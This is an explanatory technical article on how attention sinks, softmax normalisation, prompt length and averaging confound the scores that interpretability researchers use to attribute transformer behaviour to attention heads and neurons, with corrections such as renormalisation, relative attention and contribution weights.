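# Confounds in attributing transformer behaviour to attention heads and neurons

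## Heads, neurons and what makes an attribution confounded

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. Interpretability researchers try to work out which parts of a transformer, mostly attention heads and neurons, produce a given behaviour, such as copying a name from earlier in a sentence. Even GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and larger models have thousands, so researchers usually compute one number, a *discovery score*, for every head or neuron and study those that rank highest. An *attribution* is the claim, based on this score, that a given component contributes to a given behaviour. Factors unrelated to the behaviour can affect a discovery score, so the attribution may be wrong even if the score was calculated correctly.

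### What heads and neurons compute

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, at each token's position. Every layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result to them, so each vector is the sum of the token's starting representation and everything the earlier layers added. This running sum is called the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at each position into one number for each possible next token (a *logit*), and turns the logits into probabilities.

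Attention heads move information between positions. Each head has its own matrices for turning the vector at a position into a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. At position $i$, the head compares its query with the key of every position $j$ up to and including $i$:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{n \le i} \exp(s_{in})}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

Here $d_h$ is the number of entries in the query vector, and the *softmax* turns match scores $s$ into weights. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the terms sum to 1. The result, $\alpha_{ij}$, is the *attention weight* that the head at position $i$ gives to position $j$.

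Because a head's attention weights must sum to 1, each token's weight depends on the other tokens' match scores as well as its own. Three tokens with match scores of 2, 0 and 0 get weights of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. If we add a fourth token with a match score of 4, it gets a weight of 0.85, and the first token's weight drops from 0.79 to 0.12 even though its match score is still 2. A head also can't attend to nothing, because it must always distribute all of its weight among the tokens.

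Weights alone do not determine what a head adds to the residual stream. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, write the output of one head as

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

where $x_j$ is the (normalised) vector at position $j$, $W_V$ produces the value and $W_O$ is the head's share of the output projection, which maps the value back to the width of the residual stream. The term $x_j W_V W_O$ is the *projected value vector*, what the head would add if it attended to token $j$ alone. The outputs of all heads in a layer simply add up, which is why it makes sense to speak of one head's contribution at all. But each contribution is a weight times a vector, and a large weight on a tiny vector adds almost nothing. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found this pattern in BERT, an early transformer, whose heads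 give large weights to a separator token and collect very little from it.

After attention, each layer applies a small feed-forward network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, to every position separately. Its units are the *neurons*. In the simplest version neuron $k$ computes

$$a_k = \phi(w_k \cdot x + b_k)$$

and adds $a_k u_k$ to the residual stream, where $w_k$ and $u_k$ are learned vectors, $b_k$ is a learned constant and $\phi$ is a function that suppresses negative inputs. The number $a_k$ is the neuron's activation. Many recent models multiply two such readings together, but the output remains a number times a fixed vector. Neurons do not share out a fixed total as attention weights do. Their activations can still mislead, since a strongly active neuron does little if $u_k$ is short or points in a direction that later layers ignore.

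### The usual scores

The easiest score to compute for a head is its attention to a target token. *Induction heads*, for example, help a model continue a repeated pattern by favouring "C" after "A B C … A B". *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) tracks them with a score for how well a head's attention matches this pattern. It acknowledges that this score is observational, so it adds a second measure, the correct token's logit in the intact model minus the same logit after setting the head's output to zero.

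That second measure is an *ablation*, which removes or replaces a component's output to see how the behaviour changes. Ablation requires running the model again for every head, which is partly why researchers still use scores that take less compute. It also needs its own controls. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) found that a natural but faulty way of coding the ablation gave head rankings essentially unrelated to those from a corrected version.

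For neurons, the corresponding easy-to-compute score is activation size, or selectivity, meaning how much more strongly the neuron fires for one kind of input than for others. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, review evidence that a unit's selectivity can be a poor predictor of its importance for a task, although researchers have found interpretable units that change behaviour when manipulated.

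Gradient-based scores estimate how much the output would change if some quantity changed very slightly. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) distinguish two uses of the gradient for input words. The gradient itself measures sensitivity, while the gradient multiplied by the input measures saliency, the input's estimated effect on the output. A neuron can be scored the same way, by multiplying its activation by the gradient at that neuron. Gradients can fall close to zero where the output has levelled off, so *integrated gradients* average them along a path from a baseline input to the real one.

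Attention patterns may reveal little about an outcome. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a preprint, examines instructions of the form "do not say X". In the hard cases, attention to X averaged 0.011 when the model broke the instruction and 0.012 when it obeyed, while attention to the words "Do not" averaged 0.006 either way. Average attention therefore did not explain why the model failed. These figures average over all heads and layers, however, so a few decisive heads could still have behaved differently when the model failed.

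### Confounders, mediators and colliders

An *attention sink* is a token, usually the first, that receives much attention from many heads whatever the text is about. A head's *sink share* is the fraction of its attention that goes to the sink, averaged over stated positions and texts.

Now suppose a researcher scores heads by their attention to a target token, ablates them one at a time, and finds that heads with high scores have large ablation effects. The tempting conclusion is that attention to the target explains the effect. Whether it does depends on what else varies between heads. Any measured property that may be related to the score, such as sink share, layer or output size, is a *covariate*, and a covariate can stand in quite different relations to the other two variables. (In the diagrams below, "score" stands for the property of the head that the score is meant to capture, and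 "ablation effect" for how much the model relies on the head. A number in a researcher's spreadsheet causes nothing inside the model.)

A **confounder** influences both the score and the outcome:

`score ← sink share → ablation effect`

A head that gives 95% of its attention to the first token has at most 5% left for any target, so it scores low on attention to the target. If such heads also write little to the residual stream, removing them has little effect. The score and the effect of removal then correlate across heads even when attention to the target plays no part in the behaviour. For example, suppose the share of attention on the first token correlates at −0.7 with the score and −0.6 with the effect. If both relations are linear and nothing else links the score to the effect, the two will correlate at 0.42.

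*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), a preprint, provides some evidence for the right-hand arrow. It removed single heads from three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and measured accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Removing heads with a high sink share consistently had minimal effect on accuracy. The pattern was clearest in the deeper layers, which makes layer another candidate confounder. This result is also a correlation, and it fits other diagrams too.

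A **mediator** is a variable through which the component has its effect:

`score → sink share → ablation effect`

A head might attend to an earlier copy of the current word and write something useful when there is one, but otherwise attend mostly to the first token, the sink, and write almost nothing. A low sink share is then part of how the head works, and adjusting for it discards real signal. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) reports this pattern on a synthetic task. Queries for which attention should have added nothing put 99.29% of their weight on the sink, compared with 1.22% for queries that required attention to change the representation. Blocking attention to the sink altered the output about six times as much for the first group as for the second. Heads in real language models may well be messier than those in a synthetic task with a dedicated sink.

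A **collider** is a variable that the other two both influence:

`score → sink share ← ablation effect`

Suppose training pushes a head towards the sink if it rarely finds a target and, separately, if the model has little use for it. Score and effect might then be unrelated across all heads. But if a researcher keeps only heads with a low sink share, the remaining heads with a poor target match will tend to be ones the model relies on, so score and effect become negatively correlated. If score and effect each correlate at −0.6 with sink share and at zero with each other, holding sink share fixed produces a correlation of −0.56 between them. The example is constructed, but it shows that filtering out "sink heads" before the analysis is not automatically safe.

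The confounder and mediator diagrams predict the same data. In both, the correlation between score and effect disappears once sink share is held fixed. Holding it fixed exposes a spurious score if sink share is a confounder, but discards a genuine one if it is a mediator. More measurements of the same three variables cannot distinguish the diagrams without further assumptions, so the analyst needs knowledge of the mechanism or an intervention.

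Intervention helps because it removes arrows from the causal graph. *CRAFT* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about medical images, includes a background variable that influences both a head's output and the model's answer. Overwriting the head's output with its value from a clean run removes the variable's influence on the head and leaves the later computation to proceed as usual, so any change in the answer is due to the head. This measures the effect of one head's output, but it does not explain why a discovery score ranked that head highly. Even if each ablation effect is causal, the relationship between scores and ablation effects over 144 heads is still only correlational.

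### Noise, confounding and real shortcuts

Averaging over more texts reduces noise in attribution scores, but it does not remove confounding. Noise comes from having too few texts or from the particular texts sampled, and it makes the ranking of heads shift when someone repeats the measurement. If sink share drives the ranking, ten times as much text will give the same misleading ranking with narrower error bars, and replication on fresh data will appear to confirm it. In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026), adjusting for covariates removed about 88% of the signal that attention seemed to carry about gene regulation.

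A correct attribution to a head that follows a misleading cue is different from both of these problems. Suppose a sentiment classifier was trained on film reviews in which one director's name appears almost only in the bad ones. A head detects the name and pushes the output towards "negative". On a glowing review of the same director, the model gives the wrong answer, and ablating the head corrects it. The attribution to the head is correct even though the cue is spurious. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, allow for this case by counting a model as interpretable if its output is wrong but the account of what produced it is faithful.

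*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) examined 180 transformers of two or three layers on inputs unlike their training data. Ablating heads that matched signs made the models behave more hierarchically, while ablating heads that detected violations of the nesting rule made them less hierarchical. The sign-matching heads were pulling the models away from the nested rule, so attributing that effect to them is correct even if the behaviour is undesirable.

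An analyst can replace a confounded score with a better one or use a better comparison. If the model really does rely on a shortcut, however, the remedy is to change the training data or the model. Adjusting the score until the shortcut head drops off the list would hide the model's reliance on the shortcut.

### The 2019 dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers argued over a version of this problem before most of them were asking about individual heads. In 2019, they debated whether attention weights reveal which input words led to a prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if the weights do reveal this, they should agree with other measures of word importance, and different weights should give different predictions.

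"Attention is not Explanation" mainly tested BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions before a single attention layer weighs the results. The mean rank correlation between attention weights and gradient importance, where 1 means perfect agreement, was about 0.37 on IMDB film reviews and 0.1 on newsgroup posts. Replacing the BiLSTM with a simple encoder that treats each word separately raised both to about 0.65. Shuffling the attention weights often barely changed the output. The paper also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the prediction within 0.01, and found them for many texts. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative ones highlighted "was", with the same prediction. One exception was hospital records that pointed to diabetes, where a few words are decisive and changing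 the weights did change the prediction.

Jain and Wallace also considered whether noise from irrelevant words explained the weak correlations. They thought it didn't, because the same noise should also have weakened the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out tests (which delete a word and measure how the output changes), and that correlation was much stronger.

Serrano and Smith used a less demanding test, which ignored the original words and checked only whether the weights correctly ranked the importance of the inputs to the attention layer itself. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the classification changed. Removing the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, but in 84 to 90% of test cases for their main models, neither removal changed the decision. They then removed inputs from the top of a ranking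 downwards until the decision changed. In every model with an encoder that mixed information between words, a gradient ranking needed fewer removals than an attention ranking at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. Without such an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. This suggests that part of the problem was that the weights applied to vectors that already contained information from other words.

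Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen these separately for each text, detached from the parameters that compute attention, so no actual model had produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. First, they froze attention to uniform weights. On a news task, this lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, only from 0.964 to 0.960, so such a task is poorly suited to testing what attention explains. Second, they trained eight models from different random seeds to see how much the weights vary with the seed alone. Third, they gave the learned weights to a simpler model with no access to context, which did better with them than with uniform weights. Fourth, they trained a whole adversarial model to match the original's predictions with different attention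 weights.

The last test produced adversarial models with predictions close to the originals, but their attention weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found. The simpler model mostly did worse with the adversarial weights than with the original ones. On IMDB, its F1 score was 0.700 with the adversarial weights and 0.905 with the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether one wants a *plausible* explanation, which makes sense to a person, or a *faithful* one, which reflects how the model reached its output. They thought the adversarial models were a reason for caution for anyone seeking a single faithful explanation.

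An attribution is meant to be faithful, and whether it is depends on what would happen if something in the model were different. This is largely why researchers turned to intervention. Looking at the weights could not settle the matter, so the most informative experiments on all sides had already changed them in some way. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) trace the next step, when researchers began to remove whole heads from transformers and measure the loss in accuracy. Their review credits Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) with arguing that causal intervention is necessary, which overstates the paper's position. The paper defends attention against one set of experiments and offers others, most of which involve training new models.

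Bastings and Filippova instead argued that anyone who wants to know which input words matter should use saliency methods, which follow the whole path from input to output, while an attention weight reflects only one point on that path. They also pointed out that the disputed models had one attention mechanism each, unlike transformers, so the 2019 numbers do not carry over directly to a network with hundreds of heads. They cited an objection from Grimsley and colleagues that a causal explanation requires a surgical intervention, which is impossible here because nobody can change attention while keeping every other variable fixed. Later work mostly uses a weaker condition, fixing one component's output and letting everything downstream respond. This makes the result somewhat ambiguous. As Hu and colleagues note, later components can partly compensate for a missing head, and even a clear effect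 shows only that the head matters, not what it computes.

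## How attention to the first token distorts head scores

Many language models place a special *start token* before every text. This token has no content of its own, but *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that it receives almost 80% of the attention on a typical prompt in Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in its family. A head's score based on attention to another token is limited to the remaining attention, which varies widely between heads.

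### How large sinks are

The 80% figure is based on a count of heads. Barbero and colleagues averaged each head's attention to the start token and found that 78% of the model's 16,128 heads gave it more than 0.8 of their attention. The average over all heads must therefore lie between 0.63 and 0.96. The claim that "almost 80%" of all attention goes to the start token fits that range, but the count alone does not establish it. In the same family, 73% of the 70-billion-parameter model's 5,120 heads exceeded 0.8, as did 46% of the 8-billion-parameter model's 1,024 heads. Heads in the middle layers tended to give the start token a smaller share of their attention.

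A count of this kind is a *sink rate*, the proportion of heads whose average attention to the first token exceeds a threshold. Sink rates depend heavily on the threshold, which most studies set at 0.3. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the preprint *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 94% at 0.3 on texts of up to 64 tokens. Part of the gap between 46% and 94% comes from the threshold, and part may come from the texts. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) cites a third kind of number, that the first token frequently receives the largest single weight in 98% of heads in Llama and other models. To correct a head's score, an analyst needs that head's sink share on the texts that produced the score, which none of these numbers provides.

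Small models have attention sinks too. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) measured an average attention weight of 0.563 on the first position in the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 (*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*). Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025) found sinks even when they fed models random sequences of tokens (*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*).

### Why they form

Heads use the first token as a sink partly because their attention weights must add up to a fixed total. A head can put weight it doesn't need on this token with little effect on the output, because the value vector there is usually small. Gu and colleagues tested this explanation by training models whose attention weights had no fixed total, with each token's weight computed only from its own match score. Sinks did not emerge in these models at sizes up to 1 billion parameters. In ordinary models,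 they found that the first token's key points in nearly the same direction as most queries, so it gets a high match score almost regardless of the query.

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are also useful because they slow the mixing of information between tokens. When they changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the other tokens' representations if they had removed the start token. They also trained models of about 120 million parameters. Those trained on 128-token contexts developed almost no sinks and those trained on longer contexts developed strong ones, although their validation losses were similar. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), widening each head from 8 to 128 dimensions steadily raised the proportion of sink heads. Raw attention scores are therefore hard to compare between models with different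 head widths or training contexts.

The sink usually forms at the first position, probably because heads can't attend to later tokens, so the first token can attend only to itself. Its attention output is a single value vector, while every later token gets a mix. In the preprint *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) forced the token at position 16 to attend only to itself and measured how many heads then used it as a sink. The proportion rose from 0.1% to 74% in Llama 3.2 3B and from 0 to 51% in Qwen2 7B, but only from 4% to 15% in Mistral 7B. Changing the positional encoding on the first token's key made little difference in most of the five models. Peng and colleagues add that the first token's unmixed output keeps a consistent direction across texts, which the MLPs of the first two layers can detect and amplify into very large activations.

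### Separating the start token from the first position

In ordinary text, the start token is always in the first position, so researchers have to separate the token from the position to find out which one attracts attention.

Barbero and colleagues trained small models with the start token always at the beginning of the context, and 90.84% of heads passed the 0.3 threshold. Removing the token at test time lowered the sink rate to 0.05% and raised the validation loss from 2.69 to 7.56, so the model had more or less stopped working. In models trained with a boundary token between documents, which could appear anywhere in the context, the sink rate was about 65% whether or not the test text began with that token. A model can evidently learn a sink that relies on the start token or one that does not, depending on how its training data were packed.

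Kiya and colleagues instead moved the start token in trained models, swapping it with the token at position 16. The table gives the percentage of heads whose average attention to a position exceeded 0.3. In normal order, almost no heads in any of the three models exceeded that threshold for position 16.

| Model | First position, normal order | First position, after swap | Position 16, after swap |
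|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93% | 92% | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99% | 89% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 98% | 17% | 64% |

Some rows add up to more than 100% after the swap because a head can pass the threshold for both positions. In the two Llama models, the first position remained a strong sink when it held an ordinary word, and the start token became a second sink wherever it was placed. In Mistral, most of the effect moved with the start token.

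In GPT-2, by contrast, the sink depends much more on the first token's position vector than on its word vector. The model adds these two learned vectors together, so Ran-Milo and colleagues could alter them separately. Setting the first token's word vector to zero left average attention to the first position almost unchanged, at 0.561 compared with 0.563. Replacing its position vector with the second token's reduced the average to 0.017. They also traced the sink to specific parts of GPT-2, including a constant that each head adds to its queries. Removing these constants reduced the average to 0.251. Many models without such constants still develop sinks, so Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different architectures probably develop them in different ways.

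Peng and colleagues deleted the start token. In Llama 3.1 8B, the sink rate fell from 93.69% to 89.40%, with nearly all of the change in the first two layers. From the third layer onwards, the rate was 95.39% with the token and 95.35% without it. In Mistral 7B, the rate fell from 87.45% to 1.87%. They attribute this to sliding-window attention, in which each token can attend only to a limited stretch of recent text. A model trained this way often can't attend to the first position, so it would be unlikely to develop a sink there. The explanation is plausible, but the two model families differ in other ways. It also fits poorly with the results from Barbero and colleagues' small models, which could always attend to the start token but still lost their sinks without it.

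This makes the presence of the start token a covariate in head scores. On Peng and colleagues' short texts, deleting the start token did not hurt Mistral, whose loss went from 2.44 to 2.39. Two researchers could therefore score the same heads in the same working model, one with the start token and one without, and start from very different sink shares. In Llama 3.1 8B, the choice would mainly affect scores in the first two layers.

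Other tokens can also act as sinks. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) points out that punctuation can attract large weights, and proposes adding up the attention to a set of sink-like tokens instead of the first token alone. This requires deciding which tokens belong in the set. If the target of a discovery score is a comma or a full stop, sink behaviour will raise the score instead of lowering it.

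### The fixed total and what it does to a score

Take one head at one position. Let $\sigma$ be the weight it gives to the sink, $t$ the weight it gives to the target, and $r$ the target's share of everything that does not go to the sink. Then

$$t = (1-\sigma)\,r$$

The raw score $t$ is the product of two properties of the head, the attention it has left after the sink, $1-\sigma$, and the share of that remainder it gives to the target, $r$. Since $\log t = \log(1-\sigma) + \log r$, whichever term varies more between heads will dominate the ranking. The first term can vary widely even among heads that count as "sink heads" by any usual threshold. A head with a sink share of 0.80 has ten times as much attention left as one with a sink share of 0.98.

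Suppose head A gives 0.90 of its attention to the first token and 0.06 to the target, while head B gives 0.20 to the first token and 0.24 to the target. B's raw weight on the target is four times A's. *Renormalisation* divides each head's target weight by $1-\sigma$, the attention left after the sink. This gives $r = 0.06/0.10 = 0.60$ for A and $r = 0.24/0.80 = 0.30$ for B, so A's renormalised score is twice B's.

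Which ranking is right depends on whether the question is how much a head copies from the target or how selective it is for the target. If the value vectors are equally long, B copies four times as much from the target into the residual stream, as the raw weights indicate, but A is more selective. A researcher who uses the raw weight as evidence of selectivity can be misled, for instance into calling B a "name-reading head" because it gives names more attention than most heads do. B may give more attention than most heads to nearly everything except the first token.

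Renormalised attention, $r$, is exactly the weight the target would get if the sink were masked for that head and nothing else changed, because removing one token from the softmax denominator leaves the ratios between the others unchanged. It does not predict the effect of deleting the start token, which would also change the queries and keys in every later layer. When Barbero and colleagues removed the start token from Gemma 7B, attention became much more evenly spread, which simple rescaling would not produce.

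Renormalisation does not make heads fully comparable either. When $1-\sigma$ is tiny, $r$ becomes unstable. A head with a sink share of 0.998 has 0.002 left, and if 0.0015 of that goes to the target, $r$ is 0.75, higher than for head A. Moving 0.0005 of weight from the target to another token would lower it to 0.50. Even if the 0.75 were stable, the head would add only 0.0015 times the target's projected value vector to the residual stream. A ranking by $r$ can therefore place many heads that do almost nothing near the top. A researcher could require a minimum amount of attention outside the sink, but this selects heads by sink share, which can create the collider problem described earlier.

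Raw scores for two targets can also correlate across heads even when their values of $r$ are unrelated, because the factor $1-\sigma$ enters both scores. The statistician Karl Pearson warned of this problem in 1897 for ratios with a common divisor. For example, if $r$ for names, $r$ for verbs and $1-\sigma$ vary independently across heads, with equal variance on a logarithmic scale, the logarithms of the raw scores for names and verbs will correlate at 0.5. A researcher might take this as evidence for general-purpose "content heads", although the correlation comes entirely from differences in how much heads attend to the sink.

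The fixed total also produces negative correlations. If three shares always sum to 1 and have the same variance, any two of them correlate at −0.5, because an increase in one must be offset by the others. A negative correlation across heads between sink share and attention to a target is therefore partly arithmetic, and is little evidence of why the heads differ. A useful test has to compare it with the correlation the fixed total would produce anyway.

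Rankings of heads by amount of attention and by selectivity differ in real models. *Inherited Heads* (2026), a preprint on language models that process audio, ranked heads by how much attention they gave to the segment a question asked about, and separately by how selectively they tracked speakers. The rank correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.10 to 0.36 across three models. The preprint does not explain what the ranking by amount reflects instead, so sink share is only one possible explanation.

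### How averaging hides working heads

The formula above applies to one position, but researchers usually average over many. Averaging can hide what a head does, because the head may use the sink at some positions and do its work at others. Barbero and colleagues describe such a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B. It attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start token. Apostrophes are rare in most text, so the head's average sink share would be close to 1, and it would look idle to anyone who had not inspected the positions just after apostrophes.

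Heads that a task depends on can also attend to the first token. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) studied *off-by-one addition*, in which a prompt gives examples such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5" and the model has to answer "3+3=" with 7. To see which heads changed the answer in Gemma 2 9B, they copied head outputs from a run on ordinary sums into a run on the altered ones. Six heads carried most of the "+1". Replacing their outputs reduced accuracy from 86% to 0%, and the model went back to giving ordinary sums. Replacing the outputs of six random heads made little difference. Many of the heads in the mechanism attend to the first token, but mostly at positions that are not causally relevant to the task. At the last equals sign, where the model has to produce its answer, the six heads attend to the answers in the earlier examples.

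Averaging over positions can hide a head's strong attention to earlier answers at a single position, as some invented numbers show. Each example in such a prompt has six tokens, counting the line break. Suppose that at the equals sign, a head gives 0.90 of its attention to earlier answers and 0.05 to the start token, while at each of the other five positions it gives 0.01 to earlier answers and 0.95 to the start token. Averaged over all six, its attention to earlier answers is only 0.16 and its sink share is 0.80. A head that gives earlier answers 0.20 at every position would rank above it.

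Renormalising only partly helps, and the result depends on whether it is done before or after averaging. Dividing the average target attention by the average attention outside the sink gives 0.79, because positions where the head is active count for more. Renormalising at each position and then averaging gives 0.32, because five positions with almost no attention outside the sink count as much as the one where the head is active. Any "renormalised" score should be reported with the calculation used.

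The better remedy is to measure attention at the position where the model has to use the information. This requires knowing the position in advance, which is easy for sums but much harder for open-ended text. The choice of position also becomes part of the score's definition. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) distinguishes scores by whether they average over the last prompt token, the words of the query or the generated answer.

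Even at the right position, attention to the start token does not prove that a head is idle. Ye and colleagues also found four heads in the last two layers of Gemma 2 9B that directly influence the answer while attending mainly to the current token and the start token at every position. They suggest that these heads combine information already gathered at the current position, but say the heads' exact role is unclear. Dropping every head with a high sink share would have removed all four.

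*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* computes each head's sink score by averaging over all tokens in a sequence, so a head that acts only on a rare cue can score about the same as one that never does anything. Removing high-sink heads barely lowers MMLU accuracy, as described earlier, but a head that is inactive on MMLU questions could still be necessary for another task.

### Prompt length and entropy

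Attention scores also depend on the number of available tokens. At position $i$, a head divides its attention among $i$ tokens, so the average weight is $1/i$. At the first position, the head must give the first token a weight of 1. Early positions therefore raise the measured sink share even if the head has no tendency to attend to the first token.

A head that spreads its attention evenly can still count as a sink head if the text is short. Averaged over all positions in an 8-token text, it gives the first token 0.34 of its attention, which is above the usual threshold of 0.3. The average falls to 0.21 in a 16-token text and 0.07 in a 64-token text. Kiya and colleagues acknowledge that this makes fixed thresholds sensitive to length. Ran-Milo and colleagues reduced the problem by giving every text the same length and averaging only over its second half. For the evenly spreading head in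 a 64-token text, this averaging would lower the figure from 0.07 to 0.02.

Length affects attention to targets as well. Suppose a target's match score is 4 points above that of every other token, and all the others are equal. Its weight is 0.74 among 20 tokens, 0.22 among 200 and 0.03 among 2,000. The head's preference is identical in all three cases. Barbero and colleagues cite a proof by Veličković and colleagues of the general point, that attention can't stay sharp as the context grows, because there is a limit to how far apart the match scores can be. If the prompts that contain the behaviour of interest are systematically longer than the control prompts, a head can seem to lose interest in its target when only the number of competitors has changed. (This is separate from the effect of *training* context length, which changes the model itself.)

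Position can also affect the size of the attention output. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B without a start token, Peng and colleagues measured an attention output with a length of 0.87 at the first position, 0.66 at the ninth and 0.59 at the sixty-fifth. They attribute the decline to heads averaging more value vectors at later positions, since vectors that point in different directions partly cancel. Position may therefore be a confounder, influencing both a head's score and the effect of removing that head. Matching prompt lengths and target positions is a simple precaution.

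Another covariate is *attention entropy*, which measures how widely a head spreads its weights:

$$H_i = -\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} \ln \alpha_{ij}$$

The entropy of a head's attention weights over $i$ tokens is 0 when all the weight falls on one token and reaches its maximum, $\ln i$, when the weights are equal. Researchers can use low entropy as a sign that a head is focused, but an attention sink at the first token also produces low entropy. A head that gives 0.90 to the first of 100 tokens and spreads the remaining 0.10 evenly over the other 99 has an entropy of 0.78, out of a maximum of 4.61. It looks sharply focused even though it doesn't distinguish between the tokens after the first.

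Entropy splits exactly into a part due to the sink and a part due to everything else:

$$H = -\sigma\ln\sigma - (1-\sigma)\ln(1-\sigma) + (1-\sigma)\,H_{\text{rest}}$$

Here $H_{\text{rest}}$ is the entropy of the renormalised weights. In the example it is at its maximum, $\ln 99$, but the factor $1-\sigma$ multiplies it by a tenth in the total entropy. Reporting $\sigma$ and $H_{\text{rest}}$ separately is more informative than reporting total entropy. Dividing $H_{\text{rest}}$ by its maximum makes prompts of different lengths easier to compare. When $1-\sigma$ is tiny, $H_{\text{rest}}$ has the same instability as renormalised attention.

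### Relative attention

Another approach is to work with match scores before the softmax turns them into shares. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, wanted to find the features that make a head attend to a particular token. In their presentation of the work, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, they define *relative attention* as the token's match score minus the average match score of all the other tokens. In the notation used here,

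$$c_{ij} = s_{ij} - \frac{1}{i-1}\sum_{n \le i,\; n \ne j} s_{in}$$

Whenever a token's attention weight is above the average of $1/i$, its relative attention is positive. A weight above $1/i$ means that the exponential of the token's match score exceeds the average of all the exponentials. Because the exponential is convex, that average is at least the exponential of the average score, so the token's score must exceed the average score.

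The reverse does not hold, because a token can have positive relative attention and a below-average attention weight. In the earlier example with match scores of 2, 0 and 0, the first token's relative attention is 2. Adding the fourth token, with a score of 4, lowers the first token's attention weight below the average of 0.25, but its relative attention is still positive at 0.67.

In longer texts, relative attention is much less sensitive to the sink, because the sink's match score is only one of many in the average. For example, if one target token has a score of 2 and 98 other tokens have scores of 0, adding a sink with a score of 10 reduces the target's weight from 0.07 to 0.0003, but its relative attention only falls from 2 to 1.90.

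Franco and Crovella chose this measure mainly because it is linear. With the query held fixed, relative attention splits exactly into contributions from earlier components to the token's key, because the residual stream is a sum. An attention weight can't be split this way. They look for the smallest set of contributions that adds up to the total, and report that the relevant signals occupy only a few dimensions. They also found signals that produce the sink, which the token receiving the attention carries in GPT-2 and the token giving it carries in Gemma 2 2B. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) build on this method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* to trace the components behind a model's behaviour on individual prompts.

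Relative attention also has drawbacks as a discovery score for ranking heads. Match scores have no common scale, and a head with longer query and key vectors will show larger gaps between tokens, so comparing raw values across heads would replace one covariate with another. The measure also does not reflect how much attention the target receives. In the 100-token example, a head with a relative attention of 1.90 gives the target a weight of only 0.0003, so it copies almost nothing from the target even though it clearly favours that token over the other words.

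## From attention weights to what a head writes

Renormalised weights and relative attention help describe where a head attends, but they leave out the projected value vectors it collects there. Measures that include these vectors correct part of the distortion from attention sinks and can help test whether a head that attends mostly to the sink is doing anything.

### Weight times length

Kobayashi and colleagues proposed the simplest correction in 2020, which is to replace the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ with the length of the weighted vector, $\alpha_{ij}\|\tilde v_j\|$, where $\tilde v_j$ is the projected value vector of token $j$. They tried it on the 144 heads of BERT-base, using 992 passages from Wikipedia.

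Clark and colleagues had already found that these heads gave very large weights to BERT's separator token, although changing those weights did not affect the model's predictions. They suggested that a head attends to the separator when it has nothing to collect. The weighted lengths support this idea, since they show that the separator contributed little. The separator's unweighted vectors also tended to be shorter where attention was stronger, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between weight and length. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops and −0.06 for ordinary words.

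Attention to ordinary words is therefore less misleading than attention to sinks, but word frequency still matters. Rare words had longer vectors than common ones (a rank correlation of 0.75), while attention weights were almost unrelated to frequency (0.06), so a head that attends equally to "the" and "glacier" will usually get a larger contribution from "glacier".

### Contribution weights

Length ignores direction. Two vectors of equal length that point in opposite directions both look important, although together they add nothing. Cunningham and Cirone, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, instead measure how far each weighted vector points along the head's output $o_i$:

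$$c_{ij} = \frac{o_i \cdot \alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j}{\|o_i\|^2} = \alpha_{ij}\cdot\frac{\|\tilde v_j\|}{\|o_i\|}\cdot\cos(o_i, \tilde v_j)$$

This is the token's *contribution weight*. The right-hand side factors it into the attention weight, the length of the projected value vector relative to that of the output, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The cosine is 1 if the value vector points the same way as the output, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Contribution weights sum to 1 because the weighted vectors sum to the output, but any one of them can be negative or greater than 1.

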